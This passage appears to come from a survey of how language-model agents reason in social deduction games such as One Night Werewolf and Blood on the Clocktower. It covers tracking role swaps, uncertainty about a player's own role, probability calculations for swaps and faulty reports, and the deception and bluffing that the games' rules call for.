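| GPT-3.5, told to reason in writing | 84% | 47% | 39% | 35% |
| Llama 3 70B | 100% | 58% | 38% | 32% |
| Llama 3 70B, told to reason in writing | 100% | 72% | 86% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, told to reason in writing | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-4o's answers grew longer as the number of swaps rose, even when it was not told to write out its reasoning. Rezaee and colleagues conclude that it was reasoning in writing anyway, though it had seemed not to need to.

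Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, separated the two conditions more strictly. 25 models with freely downloadable weights tracked four letters in four boxes through up to 24 swaps and had to give the whole final arrangement. The largest model, Qwen3-14B, was right 99.7% of the time even after 24 swaps when it wrote down the arrangement after every swap. When the models had to answer immediately, Qwen3-14B was right 58% of the time with two swaps, the most that the eight-card One Night game allows, and even the capable models did no better than chance from four swaps on.

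Xin also replaced one step in a model's written reasoning with a wrong arrangement and let the model continue. Qwen3-14B carried the error through to its answer in more than 97% of cases, and no model recovered the right arrangement more than 6% of the time. An agent that writes "Player 4 is a Werewolf" in its notes when it should write "Player 4 was a Werewolf at step 2" may therefore base the rest of its reasoning on the error.

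Some stronger models can follow many swaps without written reasoning. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) measured how many swaps of four objects a model could read before it usually gave the wrong location. With reasoning off, the limit was 131 swaps for Claude Opus 4.5, but only 4 for GPT-5.2 and for GPT-4 Turbo, the model family that Jin and colleagues used for some of their agents. Turning reasoning on raised the limit in 12 of the 13 models tested both ways, typically by a factor of 4.6. For GPT-5.2 it rose to at least 700.

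Dai and Fan also found that, at and beyond the limit, the models could still name the last swap 89% of the time. When the prompt gave them the final arrangement, they could find an object in it 96% of the time. But beyond the limit, they located objects after a list of swaps only 20% of the time, no better than guessing among four places. So they could read the text and answer the question, but they couldn't keep the arrangement up to date. Without reasoning, one model, Qwen3.6-35B, gave the object's starting place in 9 of 15 answers. In One Night, the same mistake would be to treat everyone's initial role as their final role.

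Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to work out the order of objects after a series of swaps and found that the models learned one of two methods. The first resembles an associative scan, which combines neighbouring swaps into larger rearrangements and then combines those. This works because swaps can be grouped in any way, as long as their order stays the same. In the second method, the model first checks whether the number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out half of the possible arrangements, and then uses a scan to find the right one.

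Models do much worse when they have to watch the swaps. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) tested models on videos of a ball hidden under one of several cups. Most were almost perfect when no cups moved, but their accuracy fell sharply after one swap and was soon no better than guessing. Agents in One Night normally receive text, so this weakness doesn't affect them.

Agents that store their observations in a separate memory may also retrieve the wrong version of a fact, because the memory may hold several. In a test with real facts, such as which team a cyclist rides for, *StaleBench* (2026) found that a search based on similarity returned the outdated version 53% of the time, because both versions matched the question about equally well. *STALE* (2026) tests a harder case, in which a new observation makes an old memory false without mentioning it. The Robber's report,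 "I swapped with Player 4", is an example of this, because it makes the Seer's report outdated without mentioning the Seer or a Werewolf.

### When the swaps are only claimed

By late 2026, an agent that reasons in writing can easily track two stated swaps. But these tests list the swaps as facts, in the order they happened. In a One Night discussion, the Troublemaker may speak before the Robber, and the Seer may wait until the last round. The agent has to sort the reports by night step before it can use them, and decide which are true.

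If you are Player 5 and trust neither Player 3 nor Player 1, all 4,140 worlds remain possible. The two reports only change how likely each world is. *CSP4SDG* (2025), which infers roles in social deduction games, treats what players say as soft constraints. A possible set of roles that conflicts with a statement scores lower but isn't ruled out, and more informative statements count for more. A known swap, by contrast, rules out every world in which it didn't happen.

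Tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs point to the same division. In the classic false-belief task, a character sees where an object is and leaves, and then someone moves it, so the character's knowledge is out of date, like the Seer's. According to *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026), language models can solve this task, but the experiments didn't cover characters who later hear a false report about the object. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) found that errors in tracking the situation accounted for most of the failures on such tests. The remaining gap in belief reasoning was much smaller once the models had a reliable record of what had happened, but in One Night the only record is often the players' claims.

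Players can also argue about which information is outdated. In a One Night game from *The Stackelberg Speaker* (2025), Player 4, who is now a Werewolf, says that Player 2 swapped the cards of Players 3 and 5. It correctly argues that Player 3's information as the Seer, that Player 1 had a Villager card, is still valid, because the swap didn't involve Player 1. But Player 4 also says that the Werewolf must be someone who wasn't involved in the swaps. This doesn't follow, because if Player 5 had been dealt a Werewolf card, Player 3 would have it now. Player 5 wrongly objects that if it had become the Seer, it would have been able to use the Seer's ability. Only a player's initial role decides whether it acts at night.

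In a printed game from the hard deal in Jin and colleagues' paper, an agent works out who the Werewolf is but votes for someone else. In the second round of discussion, Player 1 admits that it swapped cards with Player 4, and Player 5 correctly concludes that Player 1 now has the Werewolf card. In the third round, Player 3 says that it checked Player 4 and saw a Werewolf, which fits this conclusion. Player 2 has already said that it began as the Insomniac and ended up with the Seer card. Player 5 had swapped the cards of Players 2 and 3 itself, so it has good evidence that Player 3 was the Seer. Player 5 still votes for Player 3, because Player 3 had said earlier that it was only guessing that Player 4 was a Werewolf. The village wins anyway, because Players 3 and 4 vote for Player 1.

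## Role swaps and not knowing one's own role

A swap that makes the Seer's report out of date can also change a player's goal. In Avalon, a Loyal Servant doesn't know who its teammates are, but it always knows that it wants three quests to succeed. In One Night, a player may receive the Werewolf card while asleep and keep hunting for the Werewolf, unaware that it now loses if a Werewolf dies. So it has to work out both who holds the Werewolf cards and whether it should want one of those players to die.

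### What players know about their own role

Players can be unsure or wrong about their role for different reasons.

| Situation | Example | What the player knows |
|---|---|---|
| The role has changed, and the player saw the new one | One Night's Robber, after stealing a card | Its new card, but not whether the Troublemaker moved it afterwards |
| The role may have changed during the night | One Night's Villager, Seer or Werewolf | Its first card and the odds of a swap |
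| The role was never the one the player was told | Blood on the Clocktower's Drunk | A false role, which it has no obvious reason to doubt |
| The role changes in the middle of the game | A Blood on the Clocktower minion who takes over from a dead Demon | Its old role, and the new one once it has changed |

A Robber who steals a Werewolf card can be fairly confident of its final role. Only the Troublemaker can move the card again. The Troublemaker is in play in half of these games and then picks the Robber's card half the time, so the Robber loses the stolen card in one game in four. The Insomniac looks at its own card after all the swaps, so it is the only player in this set of cards who knows its final role for sure.

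The Troublemaker can be wrong about its role but not about which side it is on. Only the Robber can take its card, and the Robber card it gets in exchange also belongs to the village.

The Villager, the Seer and the Werewolf know only that another player may have swapped their role. They are less sure of their side than the other players in the table, because another player's secret choice decides it.

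While the Drunk in One Night knows that its card has changed, the Drunk in Blood on the Clocktower wrongly believes from the start that it has another role. It is still on the good side, but the information it trusts may be false. Players know which characters may be in the game, so anyone who might be the Drunk should keep some doubt about their own role. No swap or other event marks the error, so the only sign of it is a conflict between the player's information and everyone else's.

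A minion who replaces the Demon learns of the change and stays evil. It is hard for the minion to plan for a role it doesn't have yet, and the other players have to notice a change that nobody announces.

### The odds for a player with a Villager card

A Villager in five-player One Night can work out how likely it is that its card has been swapped. As in the earlier calculations, this assumes that the Robber and the Troublemaker always swap if they are in play, and that they choose their targets at random. The Villager starts with one of the eight cards, the other four players have one each, and three are in the centre.

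The first step is to find out which swapping roles are in play. The Robber card is in front of a player with probability 4/7. If it is, three of the six remaining places belong to players, so the Robber and Troublemaker are both in play with probability 4/7 × 3/6 = 2/7. Only the Robber is in play with probability 2/7, only the Troublemaker with probability 2/7, and neither with probability 1/7.

The second step is to calculate the chance that your card moves. The Robber picks you one time in four, and the Troublemaker picks a pair that includes you three times in six. If both are in play, the chance that neither picks you is 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8, so the chance that your card moves is 5/8.

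The third step is the chance that you end up with a Werewolf card:

- If only the Robber is in play, you can only receive the Robber card, so the chance is zero.
- If only the Troublemaker is in play, it swaps your card half the time. The card you get is one of five that are equally likely, and two of these are Werewolves, so the chance is 1/2 × 2/5 = 1/5.
- If both are in play, the Troublemaker has to swap you with someone who holds a Werewolf card after the Robber's turn. It pairs you with the Robber one time in six, and the Robber has just stolen a Werewolf card with a probability of 1/5. It pairs you with each of the two remaining players one time in six, and each of them still has a Werewolf card with a probability of 2/5 × 3/4 = 3/10. The total is 1/6 × (1/5 + 3/10 + 3/10) = 2/15.

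| Swapping roles in play | Probability | Your card moves | You hold a Werewolf card at dawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robber and Troublemaker | 2/7 | 5/8 | 2/15 |
| Robber only | 2/7 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Troublemaker only | 2/7 | 1/2 | 1/5 |
| Neither | 1/7 | 0 | 0 |
| Overall | | 11/28 (39%) | 2/21 (9.5%) |

The 39% includes the one game in 84 in which the Robber takes your card and the Troublemaker puts it back. You may also receive the other Villager card, so in total you are still a Villager two times in three. The most likely other roles are Robber (13%) and Werewolf (9.5%).

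A Werewolf has more reason to doubt its role, especially one who wakes alone and so knows that the other Werewolf card is in the centre. The Robber and the Troublemaker are then more likely to be in play, since the six other cards fill four player places and only two centre places. Both are in play with probability 2/5, and each is in play without the other with probability 4/15. The chance that the Werewolf has a different card at dawn is 2/5 × 7/12 + 4/15 × 1/4 + 4/15 × 1/2 = 13/30, or 43%. A Werewolf who sees a partner has only a 26% chance of having joined the village, because the partner takes a place that a swapping role might have had, and a swap between the two Werewolves changes nothing.

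### Which outcome to want

These probabilities weaken a player's reason to help its original side. Let q be the probability that you are now on the village side, and suppose that you can do something that raises the village's chance of winning by d and lowers the Werewolves' chance by the same amount. Your own chance of winning then changes by

q · d − (1 − q) · d = (2q − 1) · d.

For the Villager above, q is 19/21, so helping the village is still worth 81% of what it would be worth to a player who was certain. A Werewolf with a partner gains 48% of the full amount by harming the village. A lone Werewolf gains only 13%, so a fairly weak hint that someone took its card should be enough to make it change sides. The formula assumes that an action has the same effect whether or not you have been swapped, which isn't true of every action. For example, a vote against the player who would have your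 old card only helps the village if the swap happened.

Agents seem to respond only to the role changes they see. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4 play 120 five-player games and recorded whether it chose an honest or a deceptive tactic each time it spoke.

| Initial role | Share of deceptive tactics | Chance of holding a Werewolf card after its last look or at dawn, with random swaps | Does the player see the change? |
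|---|---|---|---|
| Villager | 2.3% | 9.5% | No |
| Seer | 1.6% | 9.5% | No |
| Insomniac | 10.8% | 9.5% | Yes |
| Robber | 22.7% | 28.6% | Yes |
| Troublemaker | 1.5% | 0% | Not applicable |

(The Robber's figure is the chance that it steals a Werewolf card.) The researchers' explanation is that the Robber and the Insomniac can look at their cards again and may start to deceive if they find a Werewolf. The probabilities fit this quite well, since the Villager and the Seer become Werewolves as often as the Insomniac does but keep playing honestly. The comparison is rough because GPT-4 chose its own swaps, perhaps not at random.

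An agent can also be too confident about which team it is on after it hears of a swap. In one example that Jin and colleagues discuss, Player 3 began as the Seer and saw the Robber card in front of Player 4. Player 1 then reported swapping the cards of Players 3 and 5. Player 3 told the table that it was no longer the Seer but was still on the village team. This was true, but Player 3 hadn't seen its new card. If it believed Player 1, there was a 2/5 chance that Player 5 had been dealt a Werewolf card and a 3/4 chance that the Robber had left that card in place, so Player 3 had a 30% chance of being a Werewolf. In its private notes, Player 3 assumed that Player 5 had been the Troublemaker, which can't be right if Player 1 made the swap.

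### Confessions and invented swaps

Suppose that Alice is the only Werewolf among the players, Bob is a Villager and Carol is the Troublemaker. Carol swaps Alice's card with Bob's and says so in the morning. Alice now wants the village to win, and only she can tell the group that Bob has a Werewolf card, so she should confess. Bob already knows that he has Alice's old card, but he learns what it is only when she confesses. He should then call her a liar, because he is now the Werewolf.

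Carol can exploit this by inventing the swap. She leaves Alice's and Bob's cards in place at night and announces in the morning that she swapped them. If Alice believes it, she admits that she was dealt a Werewolf card and accuses Bob. Carol then says that she made up the swap, so Alice has confessed to a Werewolf card that she still holds. Carol doesn't need to suspect anyone beforehand, because she can name any two players and see whether one of them confesses.

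Whether Alice should confess depends on how often such announcements are true. As an illustration, suppose that confessing raises her chance of winning from 50% to 90% if the swap was real, and lowers it from 60% to 10% if Carol invented it. If p is the probability that the swap was real, confessing pays when

0.4 · p > 0.5 · (1 − p),

which means that p must be above 5/9, or about 56%. With these numbers, the bluff works as long as Troublemakers invent fewer than four in nine of the swaps they announce. If they bluff more often, Werewolves stop confessing, and the village also loses the honest confessions that follow real swaps.

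The bluff has other risks. Whichever two players Carol names, there is a 2/7 chance that one of them is the Insomniac, who has seen its own card and can contradict the story. Villagers who believe the story will also misplace any card that the Seer saw in front of Alice or Bob. Once Carol takes it back, she has told two stories, and the group has to decide which was the lie, while Alice insists that it was the second. A real Werewolf can use the same trick by claiming to be the Troublemaker and sending the group after a player who supposedly received a Werewolf card.

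A player can also hurt itself by truthfully reporting a swap. Jin and colleagues describe a game in which Player 1, the Robber, takes a Werewolf card from Player 4. One agent playing Player 1 reasons privately that it is very likely the new Werewolf, then tells the other players that it swapped with Player 4. Player 4, who had no other way of knowing, learns that it is now on the village team and that Player 1 has its old card. Another version of the agent, with a component trained to choose its tactics, claims to be the Seer and keeps the swap secret.

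The same researchers show what happens when the player who lost the Werewolf card doesn't know it. As in the hard deal, the Robber has taken Player 4's Werewolf card after the Seer saw it. When the Seer accuses Player 4, the simpler agent notes that it can't confirm its role because the Robber may have switched its card. It tells the group it isn't sure of its role and asks them not to believe the accusation too easily. The trained agent instead claims to be the Seer and calls its accuser a Werewolf.

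In their commentary, Jin and colleagues prefer the trained agent's speech because it forces the other players to choose between two stories. But by then, both Player 4 and the player it accuses are on the village side. If the group had believed the speech and voted out that player alone, Player 4 would have lost. The bold lie makes sense for a player who is certain of still being a Werewolf, but a lone Werewolf isn't certain. Player 4 would have done better to ask first whether anyone had moved its card.

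### An Insomniac with an invented past

In the printed game whose final votes were described earlier, an agent also gives a false account of its own role. Player 2 began as the Insomniac and, after the Troublemaker's swap, saw at the end of the night that it had the Seer card. GPT-4-era models played this game, and stronger models may not make the same mistakes.

In the first round of discussion, Player 2 reports this correctly. It also says that Player 1, who claims to have been the Seer and to have seen the Insomniac card in front of Player 5, must be lying. Player 2 is right about this but argues for it incorrectly, saying that Player 1 can't be the real Seer because Player 2 has the Seer card now. Player 1 could have been dealt the Seer card, used it and then lost it to Player 2 in a swap. The valid argument is that Player 2 was dealt the only Insomniac card and the Seer looks before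 anyone moves a card, so the Seer could not have seen the Insomniac in front of Player 5.

In the second round, Player 2 adopts the false observation it rejected one round earlier, saying that it is the Seer and that it checked Player 5 and found the Insomniac. To explain how it got the Seer card, it concludes that its "original role must have been Robber" and that it swapped with Player 1.

Several facts contradict this account:

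- Player 2 had told the table that it began as the Insomniac.
- It mentions that the moderator told it its final role. In this game only the Insomniac gets that message at the end of the night, so the message itself shows which role Player 2 was dealt.
- A Robber looks only at the card that it has taken, so it couldn't have checked Player 5 and then swapped with Player 1.

Player 2's story looks like an attempt to explain its present role by making up a past that would lead to it. Player 2 treats "I have the Seer card" as if it meant "I acted as the Seer". It then has to explain how it held another role before that, and picks the Robber, a role known for swapping. The story could be a deliberate lie, but Player 2 had little reason to lie, since the Seer card put it on the village side.

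In the third round, Player 2 repeats the account and adds that Player 4 is the Werewolf. It then votes for Player 5, whom it still describes as the Insomniac, which doesn't fit Player 2's own story. The account also misleads Player 5, who says that it trusts Player 2 because of its "convincing evidence" of being the Seer. Player 1 also calls Player 2 the real Seer, but Player 1 is a Werewolf and may not mean it.

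In the same game, Player 4 makes the reverse of the mistaken confession described above. It was dealt a Werewolf card, but in the second round Player 1 admits to having swapped cards with it. Player 4 could now work out that it is on the village side and that Player 1 has the Werewolf card, and confessing would have confirmed Player 1's report. Instead, it claims in the same round to be the Seer, and in the last round it says it is sure that it is the Troublemaker and that Player 1 is the Villager. It then votes for Player 1, which is right for its new side, but it had talked like a Werewolf throughout the discussion.

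Uncertainty about roles also makes One Night experiments harder to set up. In most social deduction games, a researcher can give one model to all the good players and another to all the evil ones, but in One Night nobody knows the teams until the night is over. For their two fixed deals, Jin and colleagues decided the night actions in advance so they could assign agents by final team. In ordinary games, where some players never work out their final role, the researchers tested one agent at a time in a single seat.

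### Puzzles with false role labels

A single game can't show how often a model fails to question its own role. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SocialMaze*, tested this directly with puzzles based on Blood on the Clocktower, Avalon and Werewolf. Each puzzle has six players:

- Three Investigators, who always tell the truth.
- One Criminal, who may lie.
- One Rumormonger, who is told that it is an Investigator. Each of its statements is true or false at random.
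- One Lunatic, who is told that it is the Criminal and behaves like one.

In each of three rounds, every player says that one other player is or isn't the Criminal. A program generates all the statements. The model reads them from Player 1's position, along with the role Player 1 was told, and then has to name the Criminal and Player 1's real role. A search program keeps only the puzzles with exactly one solution, about 31% of them.

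A Rumormonger can discover its real role by checking its own past statements. Suppose you were told you are an Investigator, and in the first round you said that Player 4 was the Criminal. If the other statements show that the Criminal is Player 6, you said something false. Investigators never make false statements, so you must be the Rumormonger. A Lunatic, who is told it is the Criminal, can discover more easily that this is wrong, because an Investigator may say that it is not the Criminal.

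Xu and colleagues ran twelve models on 500 puzzles, in which Player 1 had each of the four real roles equally often. The table shows how often six of the models gave Player 1's real role. The first row is for a player that repeats what it was told.

| Model | Investigator | Criminal | Rumormonger | Lunatic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the label | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
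| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 75% | 5% | 11% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 84% | 12% | 21% | 51% |
| QwQ-32B | 91% | 87% | 37% | 49% | 66% |
| o1 | 93% | 90% | 46% | 58% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94% | 90% | 50% | 61% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 92% | 59% | 68% | 79% |

GPT-4o did about as well as a player that never questions its label. The last four models, which write long chains of reasoning before they answer, did much better. The scores are slightly inflated, because an answer that named several possible roles counted as correct if the right one was among them.

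Most of the difficulty was in identifying one's own role. After three rounds, Gemini 2.5 Pro named the Criminal in 88% of the puzzles but recognised itself as the Rumormonger in only 59% of the cases where it had that role. The odds may partly explain why models recognise themselves as the Rumormonger and as the Lunatic at different rates. If the roles were dealt at random, a player told that it is an Investigator would be the Rumormonger one time in four, while a player told that it is the Criminal would be the Lunatic half the time. A model that starts from these odds needs more evidence to decide that it is the Rumormonger than to decide that it is the Lunatic.

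Gemini 2.5 Pro also recognised its own role more often when it had more evidence. Xu and colleagues separated the puzzles in which at least one Investigator made a statement about Player 1, about 60% of the total, from the rest. With such a statement, the model recognised itself as the Lunatic 88% of the time, compared with 45% without one. For the Rumormonger, the figures were 83% and 32%. It is less clear why the statement helps a Rumormonger, since "Player 1 is not the Criminal" is also true of an Investigator. GPT-4o stayed below 30% in all these cases, so its failures were not mainly due to a lack of evidence.

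Ten computer science graduate students, most of them experienced with such games, answered both questions correctly 64% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 74% and DeepSeek-R1 65%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how newer models would do. The puzzles are also simpler than One Night in one respect, because Player 1's role cannot change during the game, so a false label stays false in the same way throughout.

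### Planning to inherit the Demon's role

In a game from late 2026, a model used a role change that hadn't happened yet. *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) describes the match, a game of Blood on the Clocktower in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 played all the evil characters and the older Claude Opus 4.6 played all the good ones.

One of the good players, Harper, was the Saint, whose execution makes the evil side win immediately. Halfway through the game, Harper and the rest of the village had correctly identified Jules as the Demon and were about to execute Jules. Executing the Demon normally ends the game, but one of the evil minions could become the Demon if the Demon died, and the good players didn't know this. In its private reasoning, the minion noted that if the group executed Jules, it would take over as the Demon and the "town wouldn't have any way to know".

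The minion could therefore do without its leader, and it joined the players calling for Jules's execution. It publicly added the condition that if the game went on after Jules's death, the group should execute Harper next, because Harper's claim to be the Saint would then be the only thing left unexplained. Harper was sure that Jules was the Demon, expected the game to end and called the proposal a fair deal. In its last words, Jules urged the group to keep to the deal.

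The proposal relies on the faulty inference that if the game goes on, Jules can't have been the Demon. But the game also goes on if Jules was the Demon and someone inherited the role. Suppose the group is 80% sure that Jules was the Demon and thinks there is a one in four chance that a minion can take over.

| Situation | Probability before the execution | Chance that the game goes on | Product | Probability if it goes on |
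|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jules is the Demon, and a minion can inherit | 20% | 1 | 20% | 50% |
| Jules is the Demon, and nobody can inherit | 60% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Jules is not the Demon | 20% | 1 | 20% | 50% |

The group's confidence that it executed the right player should fall from 80% to 50%, not to zero. In the first row, Harper was right about Jules and is probably the real Saint, so executing Harper would lose the game. The minion gained from its Demon's death because it would become the new Demon and the group would treat the game's continuation as evidence against the player who had found the old one.

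## Unreliable reports from lies, faulty abilities and honest mistakes

When two reports conflict, at least one is false, but the conflict doesn't show which one or why. The cause matters because different kinds of error follow different patterns. A werewolf picks the lie that most helps its side, while a Seer in One Night is wrong only if somebody moved the card after the Seer looked.

### Four causes of a false report

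| Cause | Does the speaker know? | When the report is false | What can expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | Yes | When a false report suits the speaker's side | A fact that the liar didn't foresee |
| Outdated information | No | When a later action changed what the speaker saw | The later actions, put in order |
| Faulty ability | No | When the speaker's ability failed, or the target counts as something it isn't | Information from a different ability |
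| Reasoning error | No | When the speaker misremembers, misreads a rule or draws a wrong conclusion | The observations behind the conclusion |

A liar's statements have no fixed error rate, because the liar chooses when to lie. Evil players also say many true things. In *Tells of a Lying Machine*, a study of Werewolf games between language models, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) stress that a wolf may state facts and a villager may be mistaken. Knowing a speaker's side therefore doesn't settle whether a particular statement is true.

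In Blood on the Clocktower, abilities fail when a player is drunk or poisoned. The Empath normally learns each night how many of its living neighbours are evil. According to the Blood on the Clocktower Wiki, a drunk Empath still wakes and receives a number, but it may be wrong. The Drunk character stays drunk all game. The Poisoner, an evil character, picks a victim every night, so the poisoning can move from player to player.

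An ability can also work properly and still give a wrong answer. The Blood on the Clocktower Wiki's *Glossary* uses the word "register" for this. A good player who registers as evil still wins with the good side, but counts as evil to any character that detects evil. Here the error comes from the target, whereas drunkenness and poisoning affect the player who uses the ability, so a sober Empath learns the truth about a drunk neighbour.

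Even a public action can have several explanations. The Slayer can try to kill the Demon once, during the day. If nothing happens, the target may not be the Demon, the Slayer may be drunk or poisoned, or the player may not be the Slayer. Clocktower Radio, a website where language models play the game against each other, counted 99 successful Slayer shots and 241 fake ones in 1,560 games.

### How much one report is worth

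Suppose one player in four is evil. Each night an informer, whom you know to be honest, checks whether one player is good or evil. The ability is faulty one time in five, and the informer can't tell when. Tonight the informer says that Alice is evil.

Out of 100 players whom such informers check, 25 are evil and 75 are good. If a faulty ability always gives the wrong answer, the informers correctly report 20 of the evil players as "evil" and wrongly report 15 of the good players as "evil". So 20 of the 35 reports of "evil" are right, or 57%.

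The usefulness of a report from a faulty ability depends on what the ability does when it fails, as well as how often it fails. For example, suppose an ability checks whether a player is evil and fails 20% of the time, in a population where 25 of every 100 players are evil. If it always gives the wrong answer when it fails, checking all 100 players produces, on average, 20 correct reports of "evil" and 15 false ones, so about 57% are right. If it instead answers at random when it fails, half of those answers are right by luck. It then produces 22.5 correct reports of "evil" and 7.5 false ones on average, so 75% are right.

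| What a faulty ability does | After one report of "evil" | After the same informer says it again | After a second, independent informer says it too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers wrongly | 57% | 57% | 84% |
| Answers at random each time | 75% | 85% | 96% |

The middle columns assume that an informer who is faulty tonight stays faulty. An always-wrong informer then gives the same wrong answer tomorrow, and a working one gives the same right answer. You would hear "evil" again either way, so you learn nothing from the repetition. An informer with random faults may contradict itself, and if it doesn't, you can trust it a little more.

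A second informer helps because its ability fails independently of the first's. Both informers correctly report 16 of the 25 evil players as evil, and both wrongly report only 3 of the 75 good players as evil. So 84% of the players whom both report as evil (16 of 19) are evil.

These figures change if the faults are connected. Suppose that exactly one of five informers is the Drunk. Each still has a one in five chance of being faulty, but two of them can't be faulty together, so if two honest informers agree about Alice, they are certainly right. If an informer's fault instead comes and goes at random each night, a second reading from the same informer is as informative as one from another informer, and the 57% does rise to 84%. An agent therefore needs to know how common faults are, how long they last and how many players can have one.

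How useful it is to learn that an informer is faulty depends on the kind of fault. If the informer is always wrong about a yes-or-no question, you can reverse its answers, which makes it as useful as a reliable one. If its answers are random, they are worthless.

Registering errors need a separate calculation. As Clocktower Radio's *How It Works* explains, the Fortune Teller picks two players at night and learns whether one of them is the Demon. One good player, the Red Herring, also registers as the Demon to the Fortune Teller for the whole game. If you are a sober Fortune Teller with seven other players, one of whom is the Red Herring, and you pick two of them at random, there are 21 possible pairs. Six contain the Demon, and five contain the Red Herring but not the Demon. After a "yes", the chance that your pair contains the Demon is therefore 6 in 11, or 55%, even though your ability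 is working correctly. Checking the same pair again will always give another "yes", so you need information from another source to tell whether it contains the Demon.

A human Storyteller makes faulty abilities harder to model by choosing the false answers deliberately. The Blood on the Clocktower Wiki advises Storytellers to listen to the evil players' bluffs and support them. For example, an evil player might claim to be the Mayor. If a drunk Ravenkeeper, whose ability is to learn another player's character, then chooses that player, the Storyteller can show the Mayor. A listener who treats the lie and the false reading as independent evidence will be far too confident in the claim. Storytellers may also give a drunk player true information, though the wiki recommends making the fault as harmful as possible. Clocktower Radio replaces the Storyteller's judgment with dice rolls and simple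 rules, under which a drunk or poisoned Empath always sees a wrong number.

### "I must have been poisoned"

One faulty player can explain many conflicts. Suppose that Erin says she found three players to be evil on three different nights, and three other informers each say that one of those players is good. If Erin is right, all three informers must be wrong, which happens once in 1,000 games if each is wrong one time in ten. If Erin is the Drunk and always gets wrong answers, her errors explain all three conflicts. Starting from a one in five chance that Erin is the Drunk, it is about 180 times as likely that she is the Drunk as that the three informers are all wrong.

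In *Behind the Curtain #1* (Medway, 2024), the game's designer, Steven Medway, advises players to trust their information by default, because most of it is true in any game. When it leads to a contradiction, they should ask why it is false, since the rules allow only a few reasons. In one of his examples, the good players are sure that the game includes a Baron, an evil minion who has added a Drunk. One player works out that they are the Drunk, so they know that nobody else is. Another player claims to be the Undertaker, who learns the character of each executed player, and says that the group has executed a Spy. The Spy and the Baron can't both be in this game, and the Undertaker can't be the Drunk, so the first player can tell that the claim is a lie.

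Medway says he included false information on purpose. If players could simply combine reliable facts, a clever good team would win almost every game.

Liars can also blame a faulty ability when they are caught in a false report. Suppose that one in four players who claim to be informers is evil, and that the evil ones always report falsely. If abilities never failed, a false report would prove that the player was lying. If abilities fail one time in five and then always give the wrong answer, then out of 100 such players, 25 are liars and 15 are honest players with a faulty ability, so the chance that a false report comes from a liar is only 62.5%. Even if abilities fail just one time in 20, the chance is 87%. The Blood on the Clocktower Wiki's *Fibbin* describes a character that may give one good player a single piece of incorrect information per game. The wiki suggests it for games with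 no other source of false information, because even a small chance of error greatly helps evil players bluff.

Repeated false reports make some excuses less plausible than others. If the informer gives a false report on each of three nights, the second and third reports don't change how likely lying is compared with being the Drunk, since both produce a false report every time. A player who blames poison, however, must have been poisoned on all three nights. If that happens at random one night in five, the chance that the player is lying rises to about 98%. It rises less if the Poisoner has a reason to keep picking the same victim.

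Excuses also commit the speaker to other claims. A player who claims to have been poisoned implies that there is a Poisoner in the game, which may leave no room for a Baron that others have seen. Two players can't both blame their false information on being the Drunk if there is only one. Medway writes that evil players should build their lies around what the good side already believes and what it is about to conclude. For example, if the group wrongly thinks it has a Recluse, an evil player can claim to be the Recluse.

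### A true report that confirmed a false story

Patel describes a game in which the good side received a true report and still ended up trusting the Demon. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played the evil characters and Claude Opus 5.5 played the good ones. The Demon, Harper (not the Saint of the same name in the earlier game), claimed to be the Investigator, a good character who gets information about who the evil players might be. One of Harper's minions, Alex, was the Baron, who doesn't need to be alive to help the evil side. Alex privately suggested that Harper accuse Alex, calling itself "expendable" and pointing out that an Undertaker might then confirm the accusation.

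Harper accused Alex, and the group executed Alex. The real Undertaker then learned that Alex was the Baron and told everyone that "Harper's ping was real", referring to the information Harper had given as the Investigator. Harper became the most trusted player and killed good players until the evil side won.

The Undertaker was honest, sober and correct. Harper's accusation was also true, and Harper lied only about being the Investigator. The mistake was to infer that only a real Investigator could have known who the Baron was. The Demon starts the game knowing its minions, so it could have known too.

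How much the Undertaker's report should have helped Harper depends on how often evil players betray a teammate. Suppose the group initially thinks there is a 25% chance that Harper is evil, and a real Investigator's accusation is right 80% of the time.

| How often an evil accuser names a real teammate | Chance that Harper is evil once the accusation proves right |
|---|---|
| Never | 0% |
| Half the time | 17% |
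| Always | 29% |

In the last row, the confirmation should make the group slightly more suspicious, because a lying Demon is always right about its own minions, while a real Investigator can be faulty. The Claude players seem to have reasoned as if they were in the first row.

### Honest mistakes

Language-model agents also make false reports without any faulty ability or intention to deceive. In most games, nobody can check these reports against what the speaker saw, but *QUACK* (Yuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a game in which a program can. Six agents move around a ten-room map and see images of what is near them. Five are Geese, who do tasks, and one is a Duck, who kills Geese in secret. Whenever someone finds a body or calls a meeting, the agents discuss what they saw and vote.

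The game records where every agent is at each moment. GPT-5.5 breaks each speech into claims, such as "I saw Bob in the kitchen", and a program compares them with the record. In 270 games with three advanced models that can process images, even the best model got 15.1% of its checkable claims about locations wrong. Because five of the six players have little reason to lie about where they were, many of these false claims are probably honest mistakes.

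Yuan and colleagues also found that direct observation supported 45.0% of accusations, another player's statement in the same meeting supported 43.4%, and 11.5% had neither kind of support. One agent's mistake about a room could therefore easily become another agent's evidence.

Agents also overrate their own conclusions. *MafiaScope* (2026) presents a tool for inspecting what agents believe during a game and tests it on 30 Russian-language Mafia games played by DeepSeek models. In the opening round, agents outside the mafia left 91.6% of their guesses about roles as "unknown". Later they made more definite guesses. When they gave a confidence of at least 80 out of 100, their average confidence was 89.6%, but they were right only 61.4% of the time. A listener who trusts such an agent's confidence will treat an uncertain opinion as almost a fact.

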